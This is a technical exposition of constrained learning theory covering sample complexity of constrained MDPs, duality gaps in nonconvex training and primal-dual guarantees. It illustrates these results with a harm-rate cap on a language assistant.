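The relaxed figure matches the known lower bound for problems with no constraint. In the relaxed case, Vaswani and colleagues loosen the constraint by 3ε/8 and allow 3ε/8 for sampling error and ε/4 for incomplete optimisation, which together use up the permitted excess of ε. The figure does not depend on the margin κ because loosening the constraint creates a margin, so that even if the safest policy is exactly at the original cap, it is 3ε/8 below the loosened one.

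In the strict case they tighten the constraint by a small constant times ε(1 − γ)κ, which is εκ/B in the notation above. The constant is 1/20 in the theorem and 1/40 in the proof, but the difference doesn't affect the rate. A small margin also lengthens the computation, because the number of optimisation steps in their strict guarantee grows as 1/κ⁴.

The algorithm rounds the multiplier to a finite grid, so it can output only a limited set of policies. A union bound over the grid adds only a logarithmic factor, while a bound over every possible policy would be much looser. Tiny random changes to the rewards ensure that each grid point has a single best policy, separated from the others by a small gap. Without that gap, even slight sampling noise could switch the output from one policy to another, and the proof would have to cover both.

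Later papers extend the comparison to other settings. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows d constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) drops the discount and evaluates a policy by its long-run average reward and cost. Its bounds depend on two new quantities. The bias span h limits how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost after subtracting the long-run average. The transient time t₀ limits the expected number of steps before a policy settles into the states it will keep visiting. The 2026 online result removes the simulator, so the learner has to reach a state by acting, in episodes of H steps.

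| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Strict ÷ relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²κ²) | 1/((1 − γ)²κ²) |
| Discounted, d constraints | dSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | d³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²κ²) | d²/((1 − γ)²κ²) |
| Long-run average, simulator | SA(t₀ + h)/ε² | SA(t₀ + h)/(ε²κ²) | 1/κ² |
| Online, H steps (counted in episodes) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²κ²) | H²/κ² |

With one constraint, the last column is always (B/κ)², where B is the largest possible total or average reward. This is the factor we expect from the mixing argument.

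For several constraints, the extra powers of d may come from the proof. Buckley and colleagues cover a d-dimensional grid of multipliers, and the logarithm of its size is proportional to d. The further d² under strict feasibility may also come from the proof, because if one policy meets every cap with κ to spare, mixing it in lowers all the constraint costs at once, and the loss from the safety margin is still BΔ/κ for any d. The result for long-run averages depends on an extra assumption about how variance accumulates over time. Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound, but the part that involves t₀ applies only to learners that sample every state and action equally often.

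The sample sizes in these theorems aren't directly useful for a language model, because S is astronomically large if a state is the text so far. The ratio between the strict and relaxed sample sizes does carry over, but it has to be used with care because the theorems use the same ε for reward and for excess cost. A tolerance of 0.05 makes no sense for a 1% cap, since it would allow a harm rate of 6%.

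Vaswani and colleagues note that the tolerances for loss and for constraint violation can differ. The difference in sample requirements between strict and relaxed feasibility then depends on how much excess the developer will accept. Loosening the constraint by e permits an excess of 2e, and tightening it by e raises the loss by up to 2eB/κ. The two approaches therefore need equally accurate estimates when the tolerated excess is εκ/B, or 0.05 points for ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.01. At that level, relaxing the constraint doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. A developer willing to accept an excess of 0.2 points needs about one-sixteenth as many samples as strict feasibility requires.

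### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

The strict bounds so far show that a certain number of samples is enough. A lower bound shows that every algorithm needs about that many on some problem. Vaswani and colleagues explain their lower bound with two options, which can stand for a helpful assistant and a safe one. The helpful assistant has a loss of 0 and a harm rate of c + κ, and the safe one has a loss of B and a harm rate of c − κ. The best feasible policy uses each half the time, for a loss of B/2.

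Suppose the learner overestimates the safe assistant's harm rate by a small amount e′ and makes no other error. To be sure of meeting the cap, it must use the safe assistant with probability κ/(2κ − e′), or roughly 1/2 + e′/(4κ), which raises the loss by about Be′/(4κ). With c = 1%, κ = 0.008 and B = 1, an overestimate of 0.1 percentage points raises the safe assistant's share from 50% to 53.3% and the loss from 0.5 to 0.533.

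A better algorithm can't avoid this. Suppose two problems are identical except that the safe assistant's harm rate is higher by e′ in the second. A strictly feasible learner must use a larger share of safe answers in the second problem, but using that share in the first is wasteful. If the waste exceeds ε, the learner has to determine which problem it faces. With too few samples, the data look almost the same in both problems, so the learner behaves almost the same way and fails in at least one. Distinguishing two rates that differ by e′ takes a number of samples proportional to v/e′², and the waste reaches ε when e′ is about 4εκ/B. The required number of samples therefore grows as 1/(ε²κ²).

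The full proof uses SA + 1 CMDPs, a base problem and SA variants of it. In the base problem, one route to reward is best. Each variant improves one action in one state by an amount of order (1 − γ)κε, which changes the reward directly by much less than ε. A learner could ignore this change if there were no constraint. But the improved action also comes closer to satisfying the constraint, so the learner can take the rewarding route more often, and the gain grows to order ε. The improvement could be in any of the SA state-action pairs, so the learner has to sample all of them carefully.

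The resulting bound matches the algorithm's strict guarantee up to logarithmic factors when γ is close to 1 and ε is small. It also applies to online learners, because anyone with a simulator can imitate an online learner. But it is a worst-case bound, and a problem can be much easier if its safest policy performs nearly as well as its best one.

### Staying under the cap while learning

These guarantees describe the final policy the algorithm returns. If the learner trains on real users, the policies it tries during training also matter. The 2026 online paper bounds the violation summed over all episodes, so an episode below the budget can cancel one above it. An assistant with a 2% harm rate in half of its episodes and 0% in the rest would have no total violation of a 1% budget. A stricter measure, from earlier work by Efroni and colleagues, sums only the amounts by which episodes exceed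 the budget.

The online algorithm explores with estimates that are too low for cost and too high for reward, which leads it to try policies it has little data on. It tightens the budget to compensate for the low cost estimates, but this limits the average cost over episodes, not the cost of each episode.

To keep every policy feasible, the learner has to add the error bound to the estimated cost rather than subtract it. Constrained UCRL (upper confidence reinforcement learning), which Zheng and Ratliff published in 2020, does this for problems where rewards and costs are unknown but transition probabilities are known. It considers only policies whose inflated cost is within the cap and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With probability 1 − δ, all the error bounds hold, and every policy the learner uses then has a true expected cost within the cap.

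This is tightening with a Δ that shrinks as data arrive. Before there are any data, the inflated cost of every untested policy is at its maximum, so the learner needs at least one policy already known to be safe. Suppose that policy is an assistant with a known harm rate of 0.2%, and the learner is testing a more helpful one under a 1% cap. With no data on the new assistant, the learner has to allow for every answer being harmful, so it can use the new assistant for only 0.8% of prompts. If the new assistant then gives 20 harmful answers in its first 1,000, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about 2.9%, and the learner can use it for about 30% of prompts. That share could be 44% if the true rate were known to be 2%. A learner that updates the bound repeatedly has to divide δ among the updates, which raises each bound somewhat and lowers the share it permits.

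Learning under this restriction is slower, though nobody seems to know by how much. According to the 2026 online paper, an algorithm of this type by Bura and colleagues loses at most about √(S²AH⁶K)/κ₀ in total reward over K episodes, where κ₀ is the margin of the known safe policy. Keeping the average loss below ε then takes about S²AH⁶/(ε²κ₀²) episodes. If κ₀ equals κ, that is SH times as many as the online algorithm needs when only its final policy must be feasible. According to the same paper, the extra factors come from a loose step in the earlier proof, so the bounds don't show how much requiring safety in every episode slows learning.

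### When the margin is unknown

The strict algorithms take the margin κ as an input, but developers rarely know it. Vaswani and colleagues show that about SA/((1 − γ)³κ²) extra samples are enough to estimate it within a factor of two. The main algorithm uses more samples than this by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), so estimating the margin never takes most of the samples.

For the assistant, the developer can test a candidate safe model until the sampling error is at most a third of the measured margin. The true margin is then between two-thirds and four-thirds of the measured one. If the model's harm rate is 0.2% and the cap is 1%, this takes about 3,000 answers, compared with the 376,000 in the table. The developer can't know in advance exactly how long the test will take, because a smaller margin takes longer to measure.

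The mixing argument works with any model known to be below the cap, not just the safest in the class, if that model's margin replaces κ. Wei and colleagues also require only a positive lower bound on the margin. Misjudging the margin doesn't endanger the cap, because feasibility requires only that Δ cover the sampling error. But if the developer sets Δ assuming a margin of 0.008 and the true margin is 0.004, the bound on lost performance doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. If Δ exceeds the true margin, no model is guaranteed to meet the tightened cap, and training may find no candidate.

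When the margin is zero, the safest model sits at the cap, and no finite sample can reliably distinguish it from one slightly above, so the bound on the sample size for strict feasibility is infinite. Relaxed feasibility is still possible, and the number of samples it requires depends only on how much excess over the cap the developer will accept.

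## The duality gap in nonconvex training

The bounds so far assume that the developer can find the model with the lowest loss under a cap. This is impractical for a neural network, so developers usually solve the dual problem instead. The dual's optimal value D* can be lower than the primal optimum P*, so a guarantee for dual training has to bound the difference.

Suppose the developer has only two models and a 1% cap on the harm rate. Model A has a loss of 0 and a harm rate of 5%. Model B, which refuses everything, has a loss of 1 and a harm rate of 0%. Only B is feasible, so P* = 1. The Lagrangian is 0.04λ for A and 1 − 0.01λ for B, and d(λ) is the smaller of the two. A's value rises with λ and B's falls, so d(λ) is largest where they meet, at λ = 20. This gives D* = 0.8 and a duality gap of P* − D* = 0.2.

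The developer can reach a loss of 0.8 by choosing a model at random for each prompt, with probability one-fifth for A and four-fifths for B. The harm rate is then a fifth of 5%, or exactly 1%, and the loss is four-fifths of 1. In this example, the gap is the extra loss from using a single model. The multiplier alone doesn't determine the right mixture, because training produces A below λ = 20 and B above it, and the two tie at λ = 20.

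### The shape of the achievable set

On a graph with the harm rate on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis, A is the point (5%, 0) and B is (0%, 1). The achievable set contains these two points and everything above or to the right of either. Its lower edge is a staircase that stays at a loss of 1 from 0% to 5% and then drops to 0. P* is the height of this edge at the cap.

For a fixed λ, all pairs with the same Lagrangian value lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimising the Lagrangian means finding the lowest such line that still touches the achievable set, and d(λ) is the height at which that line crosses the cap. At λ = 20, the line touches both A and B, passes below the notch between them and crosses the cap at a height of 0.8.

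A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Filling the notch with mixtures of A and B would make this set convex without moving any of the touching lines, so the dual value is the same either way. The duality gap is therefore the depth of the notch at the cap. (Augmented Lagrangians, which add a curved penalty, can reach into it.)

The size of the gap depends on the cap. With a cap of 4.9%, B is still the only feasible model, but a mixture that uses A 98% of the time has a loss of 0.02, so the gap is 0.98. With a cap of 5%, A is feasible and the gap is zero. Adding models can also shrink the gap. A third model with a harm rate of 1% and a loss of 0.85 would reduce the gap at the 1% cap from 0.2 to 0.05. A neural network offers a continuum of models, and the question is how large a gap can remain.

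### Zero gap over a rich space of functions

Chamon and colleagues answer it in three steps. They begin with a space of functions from inputs to outputs that is much larger than the set of trainable models, and they prove that the gap there is zero even when the losses are nonconvex. The proof needs a model with some margin below the cap and two further conditions:

- The space is decomposable. For any two functions in it and any set of inputs, it also contains the function that follows one of them on that set and the other everywhere else.
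- The data are non-atomic, meaning that no single input has positive probability.

Take two functions φ and φ′ and a weight w between 0 and 1. The proof constructs a function whose loss and cost are the weighted averages of theirs:

1. There are four averages to keep track of, the loss and the cost of each function. For non-atomic data, Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees a set T of inputs that accounts for exactly the share w of all four at once.
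2. Follow φ on T and φ′ elsewhere. The space contains this spliced function because it is decomposable.
3. The spliced function's loss is w times the loss of φ plus (1 − w) times the loss of φ′, and the same holds for its cost.

Every point on the segment between two achievable pairs is therefore achievable, and there is no notch. The losses can be nonconvex because each input gets the output of φ or of φ′, never an average of the two. For w = 1/5, we can picture T by cutting the input space into thin strips and using φ on the first fifth of each strip and φ′ on the rest. As the strips get thinner, the ratio in which each of the four averages divides between T and the rest approaches one to four, and Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that some T makes it exact.

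Convexity then gives strong duality. The best achievable pair at the cap is on the edge of a convex set, so some straight line passes through it with the whole set on or above the line. The line can't be vertical, because the model with a margin lies to the left of the cap. The line's slope gives a multiplier at which no function has a Lagrangian below the constrained optimum. The dual value is therefore at least that optimum, and by weak duality it can't be higher.

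Splicing can achieve much more than random mixing. Suppose A answers 5% of prompts harmfully and B's loss is 1 on every prompt. A function that follows B on four-fifths of the prompts A answers harmfully, and A everywhere else, has a harm rate of 1% and a loss of 0.04. The best function in a rich space can therefore be far better than any model a developer could train.

The non-atomic condition fails for text. A prompt is a finite string, so every prompt that can occur has positive probability. In the extreme case where all users send the same prompt, no splice can divide the traffic, and the gap is again 0.2. Language models avoid this problem because they sample their answers. The harm rate is linear in the answer probabilities, and so is the loss if it is an average over answers, such as negative expected reward. Averaging two models' answer probabilities then averages their harm rates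 and losses. Chamon and colleagues treat convex losses, which include linear ones, separately. For these losses, classical theory gives a zero gap over all mixtures of the trainable models, without requiring either of the two conditions.

### From functions to a network

Developers train networks rather than arbitrary functions. Chamon and colleagues assume that every mixture of trainable models can be approximated by a single trainable model whose outputs are within ν of the mixture's on average. They also assume that the loss and cost each change by at most M, the Lipschitz constant, per unit change in the output. Replacing a mixture with the nearest trainable model therefore changes the average loss and average cost by at most Mν each.

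The proof uses the safety margin from the previous section, but here the margin covers approximation error instead of sampling error.

1. Over the function space, tighten the cap to c − Mν. Let φᵥ be the best function under the tightened cap and λᵥ its multiplier.
2. Replace φᵥ with the nearest trainable model. Its cost is at most c, so it is feasible, and therefore P* ≤ ℓ(φᵥ) + Mν.
3. At the price λᵥ, the lowest Lagrangian over trainable models can't be below the lowest over the larger space. By strong duality, the latter is ℓ(φᵥ) − λᵥMν, so D* ≥ ℓ(φᵥ) − λᵥMν.

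Subtracting gives P* − D* ≤ (1 + λᵥ)Mν. The Mν term comes from replacing the function with a network, and the λᵥMν term comes from tightening the constraint.

### Adding the sampling error

In the last step, sample averages replace the true ones. For a given λ, the sampled Lagrangian of every model is within (1 + λ)e of the true one, because the loss is off by at most e and the constraint's error is multiplied by λ. The minima over models then differ by no more than that. Applying this at the best true multiplier and at the best sampled multiplier shows that the two dual values differ by at most (1 + λ)e, with the larger of the two multipliers as λ. Together with the approximation step, this gives

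|P* − D̂*| ≤ (1 + ‖λ‖₁)(Mν + e(n, δ)).

- D̂* is the best value of the sampled dual problem, which depends only on the data and the trainable models.
- ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers over all constraints. It stands for the largest such sum among the true dual problem, the sampled one and the tightened problem over functions.
- Mν is the approximation error, in units of loss and cost.
- e(n, δ) is the largest estimation error among the loss and the m constraints.

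The bound holds with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ, so 95% confidence with one constraint requires δ = 0.01. More data shrinks e but does not change Mν, which is why near-PACC learning has a fixed tolerance ε₀.

The bound limits the error in a value but doesn't by itself produce a good model. Chamon and colleagues also prove that at least one minimiser of the sampled Lagrangian has a true cost of at most c + e, though training may return a different minimiser.

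*The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) proves an earlier version of the theorem that covers only convex losses. It compares the dual value with the best function in the space instead of the best network, so without sampling error the dual value exceeds its target by at most about (1 + ‖λ‖₁)Mν. The bound's sampling term, 2e, doesn't include the multiplier and looks too small. Suppose A's harm rate is 5.1% in the sample instead of 5%. The best multiplier falls to 19.6 and the dual value rises from 0.8 to 0.804, a shift of 3.9 times the error. The later bound allows for a shift of up to 21 times the error.

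### How large the multipliers can get

The bound is useful only if the multipliers are bounded too. The argument given earlier for one constraint also works for m constraints if some model θₛ is below every cap by at least κ. With d(0) as the lowest loss without any cap, it gives

‖λ*‖₁ ≤ (ℓ(θₛ) − d(0)) / κ ≤ B/κ.

The bound applies to the sum of the multipliers, so adding constraints doesn't raise it as long as one model still meets all of them with the same margin. The middle expression is often much smaller than B/κ because it includes only the difference between the safe model's loss and the unconstrained minimum. In the two-model example, both expressions equal 100, five times the true multiplier of 20.

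The same proof works for the sampled problem and for the tightened problem over functions, but each problem needs its own margin. Chamon and colleagues assume that some trainable model is below every cap on the true costs by Mν + ξ, and that some trainable model is below every cap on the sampled costs by ξ. The multiplier bound becomes B/ξ, where ξ is at most κ − Mν, so there is no bound if Mν is at least κ.

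Without a margin, the sampled multiplier can grow with the sample size and cancel the benefit of more data. This happens in the counterexample from the section on sampling error, which has zero margin and two models with losses of 1/16 and 1/8. When the noise average t is positive, the sampled constraint excludes the better model. The sampled dual value is then about 1/8 instead of 1/16, with a multiplier of about 1/(16t). At 1,000 samples, a typical t of 0.009 gives a multiplier of about 7, and at a million samples the multiplier is typically above 200. The product of multiplier and error stays at 1/16, so the dual problem, like ECRM, can be wrong at every sample size.

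### Why the order of the steps matters

The proof goes from functions to networks before it replaces true averages with sample averages. If it used sample averages first, Lyapunov's theorem would no longer apply, because a sample puts probability 1/n on each of n inputs and so consists entirely of atoms. Chamon and colleagues give another reason for this order, which is that the sampling bound would otherwise have to cover all mixtures of the trainable models, and that set generally has an infinite VC dimension even when the network's is finite.

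How strong their reason is depends on how complexity is measured. A class and the set of its mixtures have the same Rademacher complexity, because no mixture matches a given pattern of random signs better than the best single model in it. Sampling first may therefore be less harmful for convex losses than the VC dimension suggests, although the problem with atoms remains for nonconvex losses.

Starting with the network leads back to the staircase. The problem is nonconvex, and nothing guarantees strong duality.

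The order of the steps also explains why the sampled dual problem is useful. It is the sampled version of the true dual problem, whose value the first two steps related to P*. The proof uses this relation, so it doesn't need to compare D̂* with the solution of ECRM. The sampled dual problem is also the dual of ECRM, but that shows only that D̂* is at most the lowest sampled loss under the sampled cap, and the difference could be large.

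### Sequential decisions

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding result for sequential decisions. The total reward is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, although it isn't a concave function of the policy itself, because an early action changes which states come later.

When the developer can choose any randomised policy, the set of achievable expected rewards and costs is convex, so strong duality holds if some policy meets the constraints with a positive margin. The set is convex because a single policy can match any random mix of two policies. Suppose a coin flip at the start of each episode chooses between two policies. A single policy that, in each state, takes each action as often as the coin-flip scheme does there has the same visit frequencies, and so the same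 expected reward and cost. Strong duality still holds with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy, a standard term in language-model training, because the penalty is convex in the answer probabilities.

Here too, a network can represent only some policies, and its approximation errors accumulate with each token. If it matches the ideal next-token probabilities to within ν at every step, the probability of a different answer after T tokens can be as high as Tν. For a 500-token answer, an error of 0.01% per token could change the harm rate by up to 5 percentage points. This is a worst case, since many changes in wording don't affect whether an answer is harmful.

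### Equality and pointwise constraints

Some requirements set an exact value instead of a limit. For example, a developer might require the refusal rate to be the same in two languages. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* extends the theorem to such cases, but the approximation step becomes harder. With an upper limit, the proof can tighten the constraint to allow for error, so the network that replaces φᵥ still satisfies the original limit. An equality can't be tightened this way. The replacement network can miss the required value by up to Mν, so the proof has to adjust the network's parameters until the equality holds exactly.

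This adds the term M·M′·R(ν) to the bound, where R(ν) is the distance between the feasible set and a version of it relaxed by Mν, and M′ limits how fast the outputs change with the parameters. No model can satisfy an equality with room to spare, so the theorem replaces the Slater margin with a requirement that the trainable models can still meet the constraints after any small change in the targets, both on the sample and on the true distribution. Replacing an equality with a narrow band avoids the extra theory, but the developer then has to choose the width. In an experiment on predicting reoffending, a tolerance of 0.0001 gave almost the same multipliers and differences between groups as the equality did, whereas 0.01 changed both noticeably.

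Pointwise constraints, which must hold on almost every input, are harder to handle because splicing no longer helps. A spliced function keeps the average harm rate under the cap by offsetting harm on some prompts with safety on others, and pointwise constraints don't allow this. If A has a 5% chance of harm on every prompt and each prompt has its own cap of 1%, the gap of 0.2 reappears on every prompt, no matter how rich the function space is.

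Boero and colleagues therefore assume convex losses. They show that the duality gap is at most Mν times the average multiplier over inputs, plus Mν₀, where ν₀ is the approximation error for the loss. Their ν must hold at almost every input, not just on average. The largest multiplier doesn't enter this part of the bound, so a few sensitive inputs can make the sampling error large while the duality gap stays small.

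### What the approximation error does to the bound

The table shows how far the dual value can be from P* because of approximation error alone, with unlimited data, in the running case with a 1% cap and κ = 0.008. The figures come from the combined bound with e = 0 and B = 1. The last column uses the multiplier of 7.5 calculated for the two assistants in the previous section.

| Mν | Largest possible multiplier | Bound at that multiplier | Bound at a multiplier of 7.5 |
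|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 points | 132 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 points | 143 | 0.14 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 points | 167 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 points | 250 | 1.00 | 0.034 |

If a network misses the ideal harm rate by 0.4 points, the worst-case multiplier gives a bound too large to be useful for losses between 0 and 1, but the smaller multiplier gives a good guarantee. The developer can compute the sampled multipliers by solving the sampled dual problem, which gives some idea of which column is more accurate. Nobody can compute ν this way for a large language model. Chamon and colleagues concede that M, ν and the estimation errors are often hard to estimate, and that in practice developers set the algorithm's parameters by trial and error.

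For nonconvex losses, the theorem requires the set of all mixtures of trainable models, together with their limits, to be decomposable. No network with bounded weights satisfies this unless all its weight settings compute the same function. If two models differ, a decomposable set that contains both must also contain the functions made by splicing them along finer and finer strips, which form an infinite sequence, all a fixed distance from one another. But if the weights are bounded and the outputs vary continuously with them, the trainable models form a compact set, and so do their mixtures and limits, and a compact set can't contain such a sequence. The proof by Chamon and colleagues itself assumes a compact set of parameters.

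The theorem can hold under a weaker condition. The proof requires a nearby network for only one function, φᵥ, so any decomposable space that contains the trainable models is enough, whether or not it consists of their mixtures. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* already uses a condition of this kind, which requires a network close to one optimal function, and points to cases where approximation theory gives a concrete value of ν.

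Under the weaker condition, ν now measures the distance from the network to the best rule in a very rich space. This distance may be much larger than the distance to mixtures of the network's own models. In the splicing example, the best rule under the 1% cap follows A on 96% of prompts and B on the rest. A is the closer model to this rule, but its harm rate is still 4 points higher. The margin is only 1 point, so the theorem gives no bound.

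### Large multipliers and small samples

Chamon and colleagues regard a large multiplier as a property of the task. In their view, a strict cap makes the best loss harder to estimate. The bound on how far a model exceeds the cap doesn't depend on the multipliers, so a developer with a very large multiplier may still have a good feasibility guarantee but little assurance about performance.

As a remedy for pointwise constraints, Boero and colleagues cap each multiplier at a chosen limit γ. They prove that the capped problem is the dual of a relaxed problem in which the developer may exceed the constraint on any input, with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. The sampling error in the dual value is then at most twice the error in the loss plus γ times the error in the constraint. Because the penalty is proportional to the excess, the relaxation tends to affect only a few inputs.

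They tested the method on predicting whether a group of AI agents would solve a coding task. Compared with ordinary training, the method with γ = 1 had 10.0% higher accuracy on the rarer of two sources of tasks and 0.7% lower accuracy on the common one. Ordinary training has no constraints, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the multipliers.

Limiting the multiplier is riskier for a single cap on the average harm rate. In the two-model example, any limit above 20 has no effect. A limit of 10 in effect returns the developer to a fixed penalty that is too small. The Lagrangian is then 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so training chooses A for every prompt and the harm rate is 5%.

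A richer class of models lowers ν but usually raises e. Chamon and colleagues recommended simpler models for small samples in 2020, and their later paper describes a three-way tradeoff among the richness of the class, the amount of data and the difficulty of the constraints. When data are scarce, they suggest loosening the constraints as well as using a smaller model. If the constraint is a harm cap, the developer would then be permitting a higher harm rate to get a better guarantee about performance.

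But a larger network doesn't always need more data. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of K neurons, each with an output between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of its output weights sum to at most R. Any mixture of such networks is R times a weighted average of neurons, some with their signs reversed. If we draw K neurons at random according to the weights in that average and then weight them equally, some draw gives a network within R/√K of the mixture, so ν is at most R/√K.

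The Rademacher complexity of this class can't exceed that of its mixtures, which depends on R but not on K. Adding neurons at a fixed R therefore lowers ν without raising e above a fixed bound. Even so, with R = 10 and M = 1, guaranteeing the 0.04 points in the first row of the table takes 625 million neurons. The calculation covers only convex losses and networks with one hidden layer, so it gives no value of ν for a transformer.

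## Primal-dual training and its guarantee on average

Developers usually solve the sampled dual problem with a primal-dual method. They train a model at the current multiplier, measure how far the model is from the cap, adjust the multiplier and train again. This produces a long series of models, and the standard guarantee covers their average, a randomised model that draws one of them for each prompt.

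### The algorithm

The version that Chamon and colleagues analyse starts with the multiplier λ at zero and repeats three steps T times:

1. Train a model θₜ whose sampled Lagrangian, at the current multiplier λₜ, is within ρ of the lowest possible value.
2. Measure the slack on the sample, sₜ = Ĉ(θₜ) − c.
3. Set the next multiplier to λₜ + ηsₜ, or to zero if that is negative. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves.

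For a fixed model, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ whose slope is the model's slack. The sampled dual function is the minimum of all these lines, so it is concave, with no local maxima below the global one, even when the model is a neural network. Step 3 ascends this function using the trained model's slack as the slope, so the difficulty of nonconvex training is all in step 1.

With a 1% cap, exact training, no sampling error and η = 30, models A and B from the previous section have slacks of 0.04 and −0.01, so each use of A raises λ by 1.2 and each use of B lowers it by 0.3. Training returns A when λ is below 20 and B when it is above. Starting from λ = 0, it returns A for the first 17 steps, which raises λ to 20.4. Two steps of B then lower λ to 19.8, and from there the run repeats a cycle of one A and four Bs, with λ between 19.8 and 21.

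Over 1,000 steps, training returns A 214 times and B 786 times. A randomised model that draws one of the 1,000 returned models with equal probability has a harm rate of 1.07% and a loss of 0.786, compared with 1% and 0.8 for the best mixture.

### The bound on the average violation

The small excess of 0.07 percentage points can be read from the final multiplier. Replacing a negative value with zero can only raise λ, so every update satisfies

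λₜ₊₁ ≥ λₜ + ηsₜ.

Adding up all T updates from λ = 0 gives λ_T ≥ η(s₀ + s₁ + … + s_T₋₁), and dividing by ηT gives

average slack ≤ λ_T / (ηT).

In the example, the right side is 21/(30 × 1,000) = 0.0007, which equals the excess because λ never returned to zero. On new data, the randomised model's harm rate is at most c + λ_T/(ηT) + e(n, δ).

This argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the models. If training keeps returning models above the cap, λ keeps rising, and the bound reports the violation. To promise a small violation in advance, a theorem also has to limit λ_T, and this is where the quality of training matters. Suppose some safe model is below the cap by κ on the sample, and losses lie between 0 and B. Since θₜ is within ρ of the minimum, its Lagrangian can't exceed the safe model's by more than ρ:

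λₜsₜ ≤ ℓ̂(θₜ) + λₜsₜ ≤ B − λₜκ + ρ.

Once λₜ exceeds (B + ρ)/κ, the right side is negative, so the slack is negative and λ falls. The multiplier can therefore exceed this level by at most one step's increase. With B = 1, κ = 0.008 and a small ρ, the level is about 125. The excess over the cap shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

Much of the excess comes from early models, which were trained before λ was high enough. If the developer drops the models from before step t, the same sum shows that the average slack of the rest is at most (λ_T − λₜ)/(η(T − t)). Without its first 17 models, the example run has a harm rate of 1.002% and a loss of 0.80.

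With equality constraints, the multiplier may be negative, so the update does not clip it at zero. The updates then sum exactly to λ_T, and the average violation has magnitude |λ_T|/(ηT).

### The bound on the average loss

The argument for performance compares each trained model with the best feasible model θ*, whose true loss is P*.

1. At step t, the Lagrangian of θₜ is at most that of θ* plus ρ. The true slack of θ* is zero or negative, so its sampled Lagrangian is at most P* + (1 + λₜ)e.
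2. Averaging over the run, the sampled loss is at most P* + (1 + λ̄)e + ρ minus the average of λₜsₜ, where λ̄ is the average multiplier.
3. That average can't be far below zero. Squaring the update gives λₜ₊₁² ≤ λₜ² + 2ηλₜsₜ + η²sₜ². Since the final square can't be negative, adding up the steps shows that the average of λₜsₜ is at least −η/2 times the average squared slack.
4. Moving from the sampled loss to the true loss adds another e.

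For slacks of at most B in size, the average true loss is therefore at most

P* + ρ + (2 + λ̄)e + ηB²/2.

Chamon and colleagues state both guarantees in their Theorem 3. For m constraints and a step size of at most 2e/(mB²), the randomised model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 3(m + 1)δ,

- C ≤ c + e + 2K/(ηT) for each constraint, where K is a constant that limits how far the multipliers stray from their best values, and
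- ℓ ≤ P* + ρ + (2 + ‖λ‖₁)(Mν + e).

The second bound includes the approximation error Mν, but the four steps above don't require it. They rely only on θ* being available to the inner training, so the duality gap can let the randomised model's loss fall below P* but can't push it above. In the example, P* is 1 and the randomised model's loss is 0.786. This result would not count as near-optimal under the two-sided definition, though few developers would object to a lower loss.

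A smaller step size η tightens the bound on the loss, but the bound on the excess over the cap tightens only as ηT grows, so a smaller η requires more steps. Under the theorem's worst-case constants, with B = 1 and e = 0.001, η can be at most 0.002. With a multiplier near 125, reducing the optimisation part of the excess to 0.1 points then takes 62.5 million steps, each of which is a complete training run.

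The example needs far fewer steps because its slacks are small. The average squared slack is about 0.0004, so a step size of 30 adds only 0.006 to the loss bound, compared with 15 if we use B² in its place. A developer who records the slacks during training can compute this term directly.

### Training as a game

Earlier work on fair classification describes the same process as a game. One player chooses the model to minimise the Lagrangian, and the other chooses the multiplier to maximise it. If each player does nearly as well on average as it would have with the best fixed choice, their average play is close to an equilibrium and is therefore near-optimal and near-feasible.

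Chamon and colleagues describe Agarwal and colleagues (2018) and Kearns and colleagues (2018), who studied fairness across subgroups, as optimising a probability distribution over models, which produces a randomised classifier. Loss and cost are linear in those probabilities, so the training problem becomes a linear program and strong duality holds without any condition on the network. Chamon and colleagues also obtain a randomised model, but they don't need to pose the problem over distributions because the models from successive training steps already form a distribution.

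*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) analyses essentially the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues for general inequality constraints. The guarantee bounds the excess over the cap by a quantity of the order of the optimisation error plus the uniform estimation error of the whole model class, which makes it vacuous for a large network.

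### Fresh samples and reused samples

Suppose the developer measures the slack at each step on 100 newly drawn prompts. For a model with a true harm rate of 1%, each measurement has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the cap. Each update is therefore very noisy, but the multiplier adds the updates up, and their independent errors largely cancel. Over 1,000 steps, the standard error of the average is about 0.03 percentage points.

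Hoeffding's inequality extends to this case, even though each model depends on earlier measurements, because each new prompt is independent of the model it tests. At 95% confidence, the error in the average slack is at most

√(ln(1/δ) / (2bT)),

where b is the number of fresh answers per step. With b = 100 and T = 1,000 this is 0.39 points, the same as for one fixed model tested on 100,000 answers. The size of the network doesn't appear. The price is 100,000 labelled answers, and the bound covers only the average over the run.

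Noise also increases the average squared slack, which increases the loss bound. With η = 30, measuring the slack on 100 answers adds about 0.0015 to the bound, and measuring it on a single answer adds about 0.15. Smaller batches therefore require a smaller step size.

The errors don't cancel if the developer measures every slack on the same data. Suppose A's true harm rate is 5% but the developer's 1,000 prompts show 4%. A rate that low or lower occurs by chance in about 8% of such samples. A's measured slack is then 0.03 at every step, so training converges to choosing A in a quarter of the steps instead of a fifth. The randomised model's true harm rate is therefore 1.25%, and more steps would not reduce it. When training chooses from a whole class of models, the guarantee needs the uniform error e(n, δ).

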